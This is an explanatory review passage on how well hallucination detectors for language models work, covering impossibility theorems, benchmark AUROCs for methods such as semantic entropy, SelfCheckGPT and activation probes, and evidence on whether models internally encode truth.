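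A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on infinitely many questions that have a provable answer, because a programmer could add finitely many missing answers by hand. This loss of correct answers is unavoidable and, unlike the loss in Yona and colleagues' simulation, doesn't depend on any assumption about confidence scores. It applies only to subjects this hard, though. A program can in principle settle every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example. Xu and colleagues still expect current models to make mistakes there, because the time needed grows steeply with the length of the statement.

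*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises a related argument by Banerjee and colleagues about detection. They reduce the problem of a model detecting its own hallucinations to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. For example, a detector that could check every claim of the form "this program stops" would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs.

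Karpowicz's theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They show that when parts of a model compete over the same facts or disagree about the outcome, the combined answer can express more confidence than the parts justify. The answer may still be correct, and Karpowicz states that the theorems don't prove every model or every query must fail. Karpowicz adds that in the worst case no signal inside a model can certify that an answer is true, but a program can sometimes check whether given evidence supports it.

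### Worst cases and ordinary questions

The usual objection to these theorems is that they guarantee a failure somewhere but don't establish how often failures occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this case against the diagonal argument. In Karpowicz's summary, enough good-quality training data can make hallucinations negligibly rare, though still inevitable.

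The two claims are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask the first question on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the thirtieth makes infinitely many errors, but a user will see one only about once in a billion questions. Real questions don't follow this pattern, so the example shows only that the theorem allows a negligible error rate, not that models achieve one. Imamura likewise states that his theorem doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

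The objection has less force against Kalai and Vempala. They bound the rate at which a model generates hallucinations, and under their assumptions the bound holds for ordinary facts and typical training sets. But it covers only the model's output before any filter is applied. For detection, Karbasi and colleagues suggest a weaker goal as future work: determining only whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

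The worst-case theorems do rule out a universal detector. No program can judge every claim correctly in every possible world, however large it is or however long it trains. Such a detector would have to solve the halting problem. This limit matters for claims about general-purpose systems, which have to handle mathematics and computer code as well as simple facts such as birthdays.

A filter for birthdays needs to work in only one world, and a small error rate may be acceptable. None of the theorems in this group gives a minimum for how many correct answers the filter must lose, although Guo and Li's bound does when memory is limited.

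## How well detectors separate errors in tests

Only tests can show how many correct answers a filter for ordinary facts removes. Researchers have tested dozens of detectors, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download. Published AUROCs range from below 0.4 to almost 1.0, and often depend as much on the test's design as on the detector.

### Scores from a model's own outputs

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The cheapest detectors reuse these probabilities. If the tokens of an answer had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, its perplexity is

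$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right),$$

and a higher value counts as more suspicious. Suppose a model writes a four-token answer in which three tokens had a probability of 0.9 and one, perhaps the year, had 0.2. The perplexity is 1.62. If the same doubtful year sits in a sentence of twenty tokens, the perplexity is only 1.20, because the nineteen easy tokens dilute it. Some detectors therefore use the least likely token instead of the average.

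A deeper problem is that likelihood depends on wording as well as content. A model may put most of its probability on one answer but divide it among many phrasings, so that each phrasing has a low likelihood. A popular misconception, meanwhile, may have a high likelihood.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. *OpenHalDet* tests two versions. In one, the model states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the hallucination score is one minus that number. In the other, called self-evaluation, the model grades its answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is one minus the probability it gives to "Correct". Self-evaluation worked better, with an average AUROC across the benchmark's datasets of 0.67 to 0.72 on the four main models, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for stated confidence.

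SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt. A second, smaller model estimates how likely each sampled answer is to contradict each sentence of the original. In the version that *OpenHalDet* uses, the score for $K$ samples is

$$\max_j \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{sample } k \text{ contradicts sentence } j).$$

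Suppose a two-sentence biography gives a person's profession and then a birthplace. Five new samples all give the same profession as the biography, so the first sentence's contradiction probabilities average 0.05. The probabilities for the birthplace sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.7. The biography's score is the higher of the two averages, 0.7.

Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples, but it measures how widely their meanings spread. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* explains the method with a model that usually places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and occasionally in Rome. Suppose such a model gives these ten answers:

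| Sampled answer | Times given | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 | A |
| "It's in Paris" | 2 | A |
| "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" | 1 | A |
| "It's in Rome" | 2 | B |
| "In France" | 1 | C |

The grouping step takes the answers one at a time. An answer joins an existing group if it implies the answers there and they imply it, and otherwise it starts a new group. "It's in Paris" and "Paris" imply each other. "Paris" implies "In France", but the reverse doesn't hold, so "In France" gets its own group. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

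$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 .$$

The entropy would be 1.47 if every different wording counted as a different answer, and 0.50 if looser grouping put "In France" with "Paris". This example counts each answer equally, whereas the standard version of the method weights each one by the probability the model gave it.

In this example, the entropy is a score for the question, so it is 0.80 whether the user receives "Paris" or "It's in Rome", and a filter flags both answers or neither. SelfCheckGPT scores the particular answer, and would normally rate "It's in Rome" as more suspicious because most of the samples contradict it.

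### Semantic entropy since 2024

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested their new detector, semantic entropy, on five sets of questions with six models. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for a form of self-evaluation, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy's scores were stable across model families, at 0.78 to 0.81. The researchers counted every wrong answer as an error, including consistent ones that the method can't catch, so these scores probably understate how well it finds the arbitrary errors it was designed for.

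Scientific American reports the gain as "about 10 percent more accuracy", which seems to refer to the nine or ten points of AUROC. In the same article, Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist not involved in the work, says it "only covers one little corner of this space".

Farquhar and colleagues adapted the method to longer texts and tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people. They extracted 150 factual claims and labelled each by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions, with the original claim counted as an additional answer. These scores had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But the test is small, because the 150 claims cover only 21 people and errors about the same person are likely to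 occur together.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy averaged only 0.58 to 0.62 on the four main models. It scored 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that Farquhar and colleagues had also used, but plain perplexity beat it there on every model. The comparison with Farquhar and colleagues' results isn't exact, because *OpenHalDet* drew five samples per question instead of ten and used a different model to decide which answers imply each other. It also covered tasks such as step-by-step mathematics, where two correct solutions may not imply each other sentence by sentence.

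Self-evaluation has overtaken semantic entropy in these newer tests. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that self-evaluation seemed to improve with model size. On Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in *OpenHalDet*, self-evaluation beat semantic entropy on all seven datasets tested, averaging 0.74 against 0.62. It also scored highest of the six detectors that Cherif tested on much smaller models, although its AUROC was only 0.688. Measuring agreement between repeated answers came second at 0.638.

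Semantic entropy did worst on medical images. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* compares nine detectors on five models that answered 4,392 questions about pictures from inside the digestive tract. Semantic entropy averaged 0.49, about the same as guessing. Four scores based on token probabilities averaged 0.60 to 0.66, and those that used the most uncertain token did better than those that averaged over the whole answer. A probe trained on other answers from the same model reached 0.80 to 0.93.

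Sampling can miss errors that a model repeats, as one case from that benchmark shows. When shown a picture of the cecum, the model Lingshu-32B answered "colon" in eight of ten samples and "cecum" in two. SelfCheckGPT gave the wrong answer a score of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a filter would almost certainly let it through. The cecum is the pouch where the large intestine begins, so "colon" is close to correct. The automatic scorer used to label the answers counted anything below a perfect score as a hallucination, so some of the consistent answers labeled as errors in this test may be similarly imprecise.

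### Results by task and by access

*OpenHalDet*, released in June 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. It tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets and reports full results for four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model writes its own answers, and all the detectors score those same answers. The language model GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with reference answers and labels it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark excludes abstentions.

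Some detectors use only text, some also use token probabilities, and some use internal activations. On average, the kind of access made little difference. Depending on the model, detectors that used only text averaged 0.61 to 0.68, those that used probabilities 0.65 to 0.68, and those that used activations 0.65 to 0.69.

The best detectors differ more. For each task, this table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models, using the best detector for each model.

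| Task | Best detector using text or probabilities | Best detector using activations |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (8 datasets) | 0.71–0.77 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Answering from supplied documents | 0.62–0.75 | 0.70–0.84 |
| Summarising news | 0.60–0.70 | 0.62–0.68 |
| School mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.77–0.83 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Problems that require a theorem | 0.71–0.74 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Writing code (2 datasets) | 0.65–0.77 | 0.63–0.77 |
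| Calling software tools | 0.70–0.83 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.65–0.80 | 0.72–0.75 |

Activations help most with tool calls, where the model has to pick a tool and write a precise command. They don't reliably help with code or summaries. The two best detectors overall, SAPLMA and MIND, are probes trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, an advantage that text-only detectors don't have. CCS, which also reads activations but learns without labels, averaged only 0.57 to 0.60.

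These ranges overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because they use the best detector for each model and task, picked after the results are known. A developer has to choose a detector beforehand. *OpenHalDet* also uses the test data to decide whether a high or a low score means "hallucination", which a developer couldn't do in deployment. A detector that ranks answers slightly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.45, is therefore reported as 0.55, and no detector can fall below 0.5. On the smallest test set, which has 33 programming problems, a detector that scored at random would average nearly 0.6 under this rule.

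In one test, self-evaluation by Qwen3-14B separated errors from correct answers almost cleanly, with an AUROC of 0.9985 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. But Qwen3-14B makes very few mistakes on such problems. The published scores are consistent with 135 correct answers and five errors, in which case the detector would have correctly ranked 674 of the 675 possible pairs of one correct answer and one error. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, the same method on the same model had an AUROC of only 0.64.

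Detectors also differ widely in running time. In a timing test with a 3-billion-parameter model, processing up to 100 examples took 4.5 seconds with perplexity, 174 with self-evaluation and 444 with semantic entropy, which spent most of that time generating extra answers.

### What the labels count as an error

An AUROC also depends on how the labeller decides what is wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that question sets usually supply only a short reference answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra, which was chosen in 1908", but the reference is only "Canberra". The date is correct, so a labeller who checks whether the answer is true will accept it, but one who checks whether the reference supports everything in the answer will reject it.

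To see what automatic labels measure, Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.81). The automatic methods were word-overlap measures, which many papers on detectors have used, and seven language models acting as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them agreed with the human labels less than the two people agreed with each other. For most pairings of a judge and an answering model, a prompt about factual correctness matched the human labels better than a prompt about support. The support prompt was stricter, and most of its errors were correct answers labelled as hallucinations.

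Such labels would favour a detector that just rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong, since long answers contain more details that the reference doesn't mention. How much this affects *OpenHalDet* is unclear, because it instructs GPT-4o-mini to penalise "fabricated facts" but describes the label in its appendix as also covering unsupported content.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Datasets that supply ready-made wrong answers create a more serious problem. HaluEval, a popular benchmark, pairs each question with a correct answer and a false one written by ChatGPT. Researchers who test a probe on such data put these answers into the model's prompt and record its activations as it processes them, instead of recording activations when the model makes its own mistakes.

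Those activations carry information about the words in the prompt. If ChatGPT's invented answers tend to be longer than the correct ones, or phrased differently, a probe can score highly by recognising the style, without detecting anything about the information stored in the model. That style is missing when the model makes its own mistakes. This would also explain why only the hallucinations written on request stood apart on Chen and colleagues' map.

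In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (May 2026) tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, four of which put answer text in the prompt. They also ran a few of the methods on eleven more models. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model answered the same questions freely and they tested DRIFT on those answers. An appendix table gives the first score as 0.91, which would make the drop 0.29 instead of 0.34. Either way, most of the apparent ability to separate errors disappeared.

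They also built a control that compares only the words of the answers and uses nothing from inside the model. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. This is weaker evidence than the rerun because the control measures how similar a false answer is to the reference answer, which no real detector would have. The printed formula also gives the same value for both answers in a pair, so the code must do something slightly different.

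The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, are supposed to be free of this problem, but DRIFT and SAPLMA scored very differently on them. On HaluBench, both reached about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, and each averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. On RAGTruth, they scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. SelfCheckGPT was near chance on both datasets, at 0.54.

The high figure is open to doubt. An automated judge produced the HaluBench labels, and a probe may learn patterns specific to that judge. The word-comparison control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results table but about 0.50 in a figure in the same paper. The table also lists 0.97 for a method that, according to the caption, works only when the prompt contains the answer. HaluBench may therefore contain more textual clues than Hussain and Kantarcioglu assume.

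The low figure is uncertain too. The paper's text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table also lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary between samples, and 0.39 for the probe PRISM. The test set had about 100 responses, a fifth of the 500 in the dataset. With so few, a detector that guesses will often score anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, so scores in that range can't distinguish a useless detector from a weak one. The 0.78 is far outside that range, so either the entry is a mistake or that method worked.

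*OpenHalDet* got much better results with RAGTruth's prompts, where SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. The most likely explanation is that the models in *OpenHalDet* wrote their own answers, while Llama-3.3-70B in *PARALLAX* must have read another model's, because RAGTruth's expert labels belong to responses from earlier models. A model's activations may reveal more about its own guesses than about another model's. The labels also differ, since the original RAGTruth annotators missed many hallucinations and GPT-4o-mini labelled the new answers. The near-chance scores in *PARALLAX* are therefore poor evidence about a filter that checks a model's own output as the model writes it.

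### Errors caught at a fixed false-positive rate

Someone who runs a filter needs to know how many errors it catches when it may flag only a small share of correct answers, such as 5%. Few papers report this, but *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) does for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its score counts how many independent directions a model's activations spread over as the model reads a text, on the theory that they spread further when a claim conflicts with what the model has stored. The paper compares this score with perplexity and with Hidden Score, an earlier score based on activations. The tests use FAVA, a set of model responses with annotated errors, and the summaries in RAGTruth.

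| Detector and test | AUROC | Errors caught at about 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| D-Score, FAVA | 0.63–0.67 | 13–18% |
| Hidden Score, FAVA | 0.57–0.58 | 10–12% |
| Perplexity, FAVA | 0.53–0.54 | 4% |
| D-Score, RAGTruth summaries | 0.57–0.62 | 12–14% |
| Hidden Score, RAGTruth summaries | 0.52–0.55 | 8–16% |

Flagging 5% of all responses at random would catch 5% of the errors, so at this threshold perplexity did worse than chance even though its AUROC was above 0.5. A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer errors than another detector. On RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B, D-Score had an AUROC of 0.62 and caught 13% of the errors, while Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.55 and caught 16%. The D-Score figures are somewhat inflated because Raimondi and colleagues chose the best layer of each model after seeing the results.

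For other detectors, we can estimate these rates from the AUROC if we assume, as before, that the scores of correct answers and errors follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors caught at 5% false positives | Errors caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 29% |
| 0.79 (semantic entropy in 2024) | 31% | 44% |
| 0.91 (best probes on HaluBench) | 60% | 73% |

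Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 answers wrong. A filter with an AUROC of 0.79, set to flag 5% of correct answers, would remove 77 errors and 38 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining answers would fall only from 25% to about 20%. To catch 95% of the errors, the same filter would have to flag 69% of the correct answers. A filter with an AUROC of 0.91 and the same 5% setting would still leave an error rate of 12%.

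The bell curves are an assumption, but one published detector fits them closely. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tests an activation-based score on the answer options of multiple-choice science questions and reports an AUROC of 0.69. At a threshold of zero, the score flags 57% of wrong options and 30% of correct ones. The fitted curves imply that it would catch 18% of errors at a 5% false positive rate and 29% at 10%. At the zero threshold, 85% of the flagged options are wrong, but only because three quarters of all the options are wrong. For a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, the same detection rates would mean that 39% of flagged answers are wrong.

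Some detectors catch most errors if users will tolerate many false alarms. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests one on LLaDA, a model that refines a whole passage over many steps instead of writing word by word. With a false positive rate of at most 30%, the detector caught 66% of errors on TriviaQA, 69% on questions that combine several facts, and 88% on PopQA, another factual question set. It often raised the alarm early, after a median of 8 of the 128 steps on PopQA. But a filter that removed up to 30% of correct answers would be hard to accept in most products.

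### Evidence from frontier models

The tests so far mostly use open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and often far fewer. *OpenHalDet* and *PARALLAX* include no closed models, partly because many of their detectors need activations that companies don't release. Their AUROCs may therefore not hold for the strongest current systems, which make different mistakes and may judge their own answers better.

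Kalai and colleagues' answer-twice filter caught about 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on SimpleQA but also discarded 14% of its correct answers. Assuming bell-curve score distributions, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.86 to match this, which is higher than sampling methods usually reach on small models. Cacioli reports a lower AUROC of about 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though on different questions.

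The best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms comes from a frontier model that checks someone else's text. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 20 of them. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 (85%) and wrongly flagged about three of the other 1,141 (0.3%). Qwen3-32B, a smaller model trained for the task, caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 252 reviews.

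The test included only 20 errors, so the true catch rate for Claude Opus 4.7 could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The low false alarm rate is more certain because it is based on more than 1,100 reviews. A filter this precise would remove almost no correct text, even though errors are rare. But statements in a review are about a particular paper, so the task is closer to checking a summary against its source than to recalling an obscure fact such as someone's birthday.

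## Whether models hold a hidden signal of truth

Scores for errors and correct answers may overlap in these tests only because the detectors are weak. A language model computes many thousands of numbers for every token it writes, but the text shows only the resulting token. If those numbers reflect whether a statement is true, a detector that used them well could separate errors from correct answers that sound equally confident. Yona and colleagues' conjecture that filtering must always remove some correct answers would then be wrong.

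### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe takes such a list and estimates whether the answer is wrong. To train one, researchers collect answers from a model, label each as correct or wrong, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

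$$p = \sigma(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the $h$'s are the activations. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ tends to be high for wrong answers and low for correct ones. The language model itself stays the same.

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 gives a sum of 1.5, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.82 that the answer is wrong. A token with activations of 0.2 and 0.9 gives a sum of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18.

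*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whether the answer is right depends on the word "Hartford", but earlier probes typically read the last token of the response. Moving the probe to the answer itself raised its AUROC on trivia questions from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama-3-8B. On mathematics, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama. So at least some of the overlap between correct and incorrect answers in older tests came from probing the wrong token.

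Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extended probes to long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a model's responses and label it as supported or hallucinated. They then trained one linear probe on the unchanged model and another together with a small add-on to the model's weights. They scored each name or date by its highest-scoring token, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B.

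| Detector | AUROC, long answers | Errors caught at 10% false positives, long answers | AUROC, trivia | Errors caught at 10% false positives, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Linear probe with add-on | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The version with the add-on also reached 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics, neither of which was in its training data.

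The labels leave some doubt about the long-answer figures. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If the method made random mistakes at those rates on the models' real answers, even a perfect detector would score an AUROC of at most about 0.82, by the formula for faulty labels. The probe scored 0.90. Either the labels on real answers are more accurate than the planted-error test suggests, or the probe, which was trained and tested on Claude's labels, has partly learned to predict Claude's labelling mistakes.

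The probe still removed many correct answers when Obeso and colleagues used it as a filter on SimpleQA. They stopped Llama-3.3-70B and substituted an abstention as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without the filter, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use.

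### Ranking the right answer without giving it

The idea that a model's activations carry a signal of truth is older than these results. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier, SAPLMA, on activations from models processing true and false statements. On topics left out of training, its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark found that simple true and false statements tend to separate along a single direction in a model's activations, and that a direction learned from one kind of fact often worked for another.

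Such a classifier can detect errors even if the model doesn't store the right answer. For example, a model's activations may differ when a name is unfamiliar, and a probe that detects this difference will catch many errors. To avoid this problem, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared candidate answers to the same question and measured how often a score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations ranks the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

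The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Its output probabilities ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in only three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised this to five, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

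Across all the questions, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best output score for every model and every type of fact. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence that a model can store more than its answers show, but it offers little support for a filter. The probe gave "Volvo", a correct answer, a score of only 0.08, just above the 0.065 it gave "BMW Group". That difference is enough to rank the answers to one question, but a filter applies the same threshold to every question, and almost any threshold would reject "Volvo". The probe also helped only modestly in choosing among answers. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3% of the questions, while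 the probe's top choice was correct for 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's activations, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text answers do, especially for less common statistics. This can work even if the language model has not stored each statistic. If its activations reflect how rich or urban a region is, a few dozen examples may be enough for the linear model to estimate a statistic for other regions.

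### How much the activations add

Orgad and colleagues' results show that a probe can predict a model's errors without access to its answers. On trivia, a probe trained on Mistral-7B's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.76. The probe must have relied on something about the question, such as how likely the model was to get it right.

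Two papers from late 2026 tried to control for this kind of information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based on features of the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty. The activations improved accuracy in predicting correct answers by 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within experimental noise, and reduced it by 2.5 points on the most obscure questions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to a detector that already uses output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, they raised it by less than 0.005 because there was almost nothing left to gain. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the question was about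 already gave an AUROC of 0.98.

Obeso and colleagues tested each of their five probes on text that other models had written, and the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. They take this as a sign that the probes detect general features of factuality. But a model reading another model's text has no access to that model's internal uncertainty, so the probe must rely on the text or on what the reading model has learned. Most of the probe's success therefore doesn't depend on a private signal in the model that wrote the answer. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that what the reading model has learned matters.

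Transfer between tasks is less reliable. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes did no better than scores based on token probabilities, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Obeso and colleagues' probes did transfer to mathematics, perhaps because their training data was much broader. But when they trained probes only on short answers, the probes stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind on long ones, no matter how many short examples they added.

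### The paper that changed its conclusion

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first made one of the boldest cases for a hidden signal. They took 50 multiple-choice science questions and computed the average difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong options. They then scored each option by how far its activations lie in the direction of that difference. The method needs no training in the usual sense, and it came within about two percentage points of a trained probe.

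In the first version, five models chose the right option far more often when this score, rather than output probability, was used to select their answers. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on the science questions rose from 48% to 80%. As a hallucination detector on a smaller Qwen model, the score had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for output probability. This detector's scores closely fitted two bell curves in the earlier tests. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the model contains more information about correctness than its behaviour reflects.

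The comparison was weak, however, because it measured "output probability" as the average log-probability of each option's wording, given only the question. Like perplexity, this score depends on phrasing as well as content. The usual way to give a model a multiple-choice test is to show it all the options with letters and ask it to choose one.

The later version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, makes that comparison for 12 models. In all 36 combinations of model and knowledge test, the direction scored below the best result from the lettered options. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge would therefore appear in the models' answers if they were asked properly. The new comparison tests choices between options, so it doesn't directly replace the detector's 0.693, but the 0.578 that made this figure look impressive came from the same weak baseline.

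The exception was TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. In the first version, a direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%, while a direction computed from science questions added only 5 to 13 points for the three smaller models. The models may have read both the misconceptions and the articles that debunk them, and repeat the more common version. Another possible explanation is that the true and false answers in TruthfulQA are worded differently, and 50 examples might be enough to learn the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control, which compared only words, did reach 0.69 on that dataset.

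The first version also contained a warning about using the score on free text. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one among the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the lack of improvement to the difference in format between short answer options and full sentences.

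### Errors that the model makes with confidence

A model can confidently give a wrong answer to a question it can also answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases by taking questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asking them again with different instructions in front. Depending on the model and the wording, 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

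Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, as measured by token probabilities or semantic entropy. Filters based on certainty did much worse on them than on other errors. Linear probes did only slightly worse, and improved a little when Simhi and colleagues trained them on extra examples of confident errors. So activations can reveal an error even when the output is confident. Here the right answer was somewhere in the model, and pushing the activations in the direction typical of correct answers restored it in 13% to 21% of cases. The same treatment fixed only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

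Probes do much worse when a wrong answer follows a pattern that is usually right. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with details such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on half of them. They linked surnames to these details, as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and varied how often the link held. Some detectors worked well when surnames were unrelated to the details, but most, including linear probes, failed when the link held 90% of the time. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the link grew stronger, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

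Wang and colleagues tested existing models on SimpleQA and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident when these things appeared together more often. On two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as this association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance on the fifth of answers with the strongest association.

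They also prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. In one region of the data, a pattern predicts the answer 99% of the time, and elsewhere the answer is a coin toss. A model that memorises its examples and generalises well becomes almost as confident about new cases in the first region as the pattern justifies, so a filter with any confidence threshold below 0.98 lets those guesses through. The theorem counts all of them as hallucinations, although 99% would be right. If only false answers counted, 1% of the guesses let through in that region would be errors, and the filter could not identify them because cases that break the pattern look the same as cases that follow it.

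### Unsure or misinformed

Suppose every page in a model's training data that mentions a person's birthday gives 3 July. In one case the date is correct, and in another all the pages repeat the same mistake. The training text is identical in both cases, so the same training run produces identical weights, and the model computes identical activations when a user asks for the date. Any probe must therefore give the correct answer and the wrong one the same score.

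Reading a model's internal state cannot reveal a falsehood the model has learned as fact unless something else in the model conflicts with it. For example, if the model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, but another page in its training data describes that person's birthday party in a different month, the activations may reflect the conflict and a probe may detect it. A probe can also learn from its labels that some kinds of claim are often false, but it will then tend to flag true claims of the same kind.

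Unlike correctness, uncertainty is a property of the model itself. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday, no date had a clear lead, and a probe can in principle detect that. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the same distinction about refusals. The model's activations must encode whether it will refuse or invent an answer, because the model makes that choice, but they need not encode whether the answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. However, Guo and Li's theorem shows that when a model has too little memory, an invented answer may look like a stored one.

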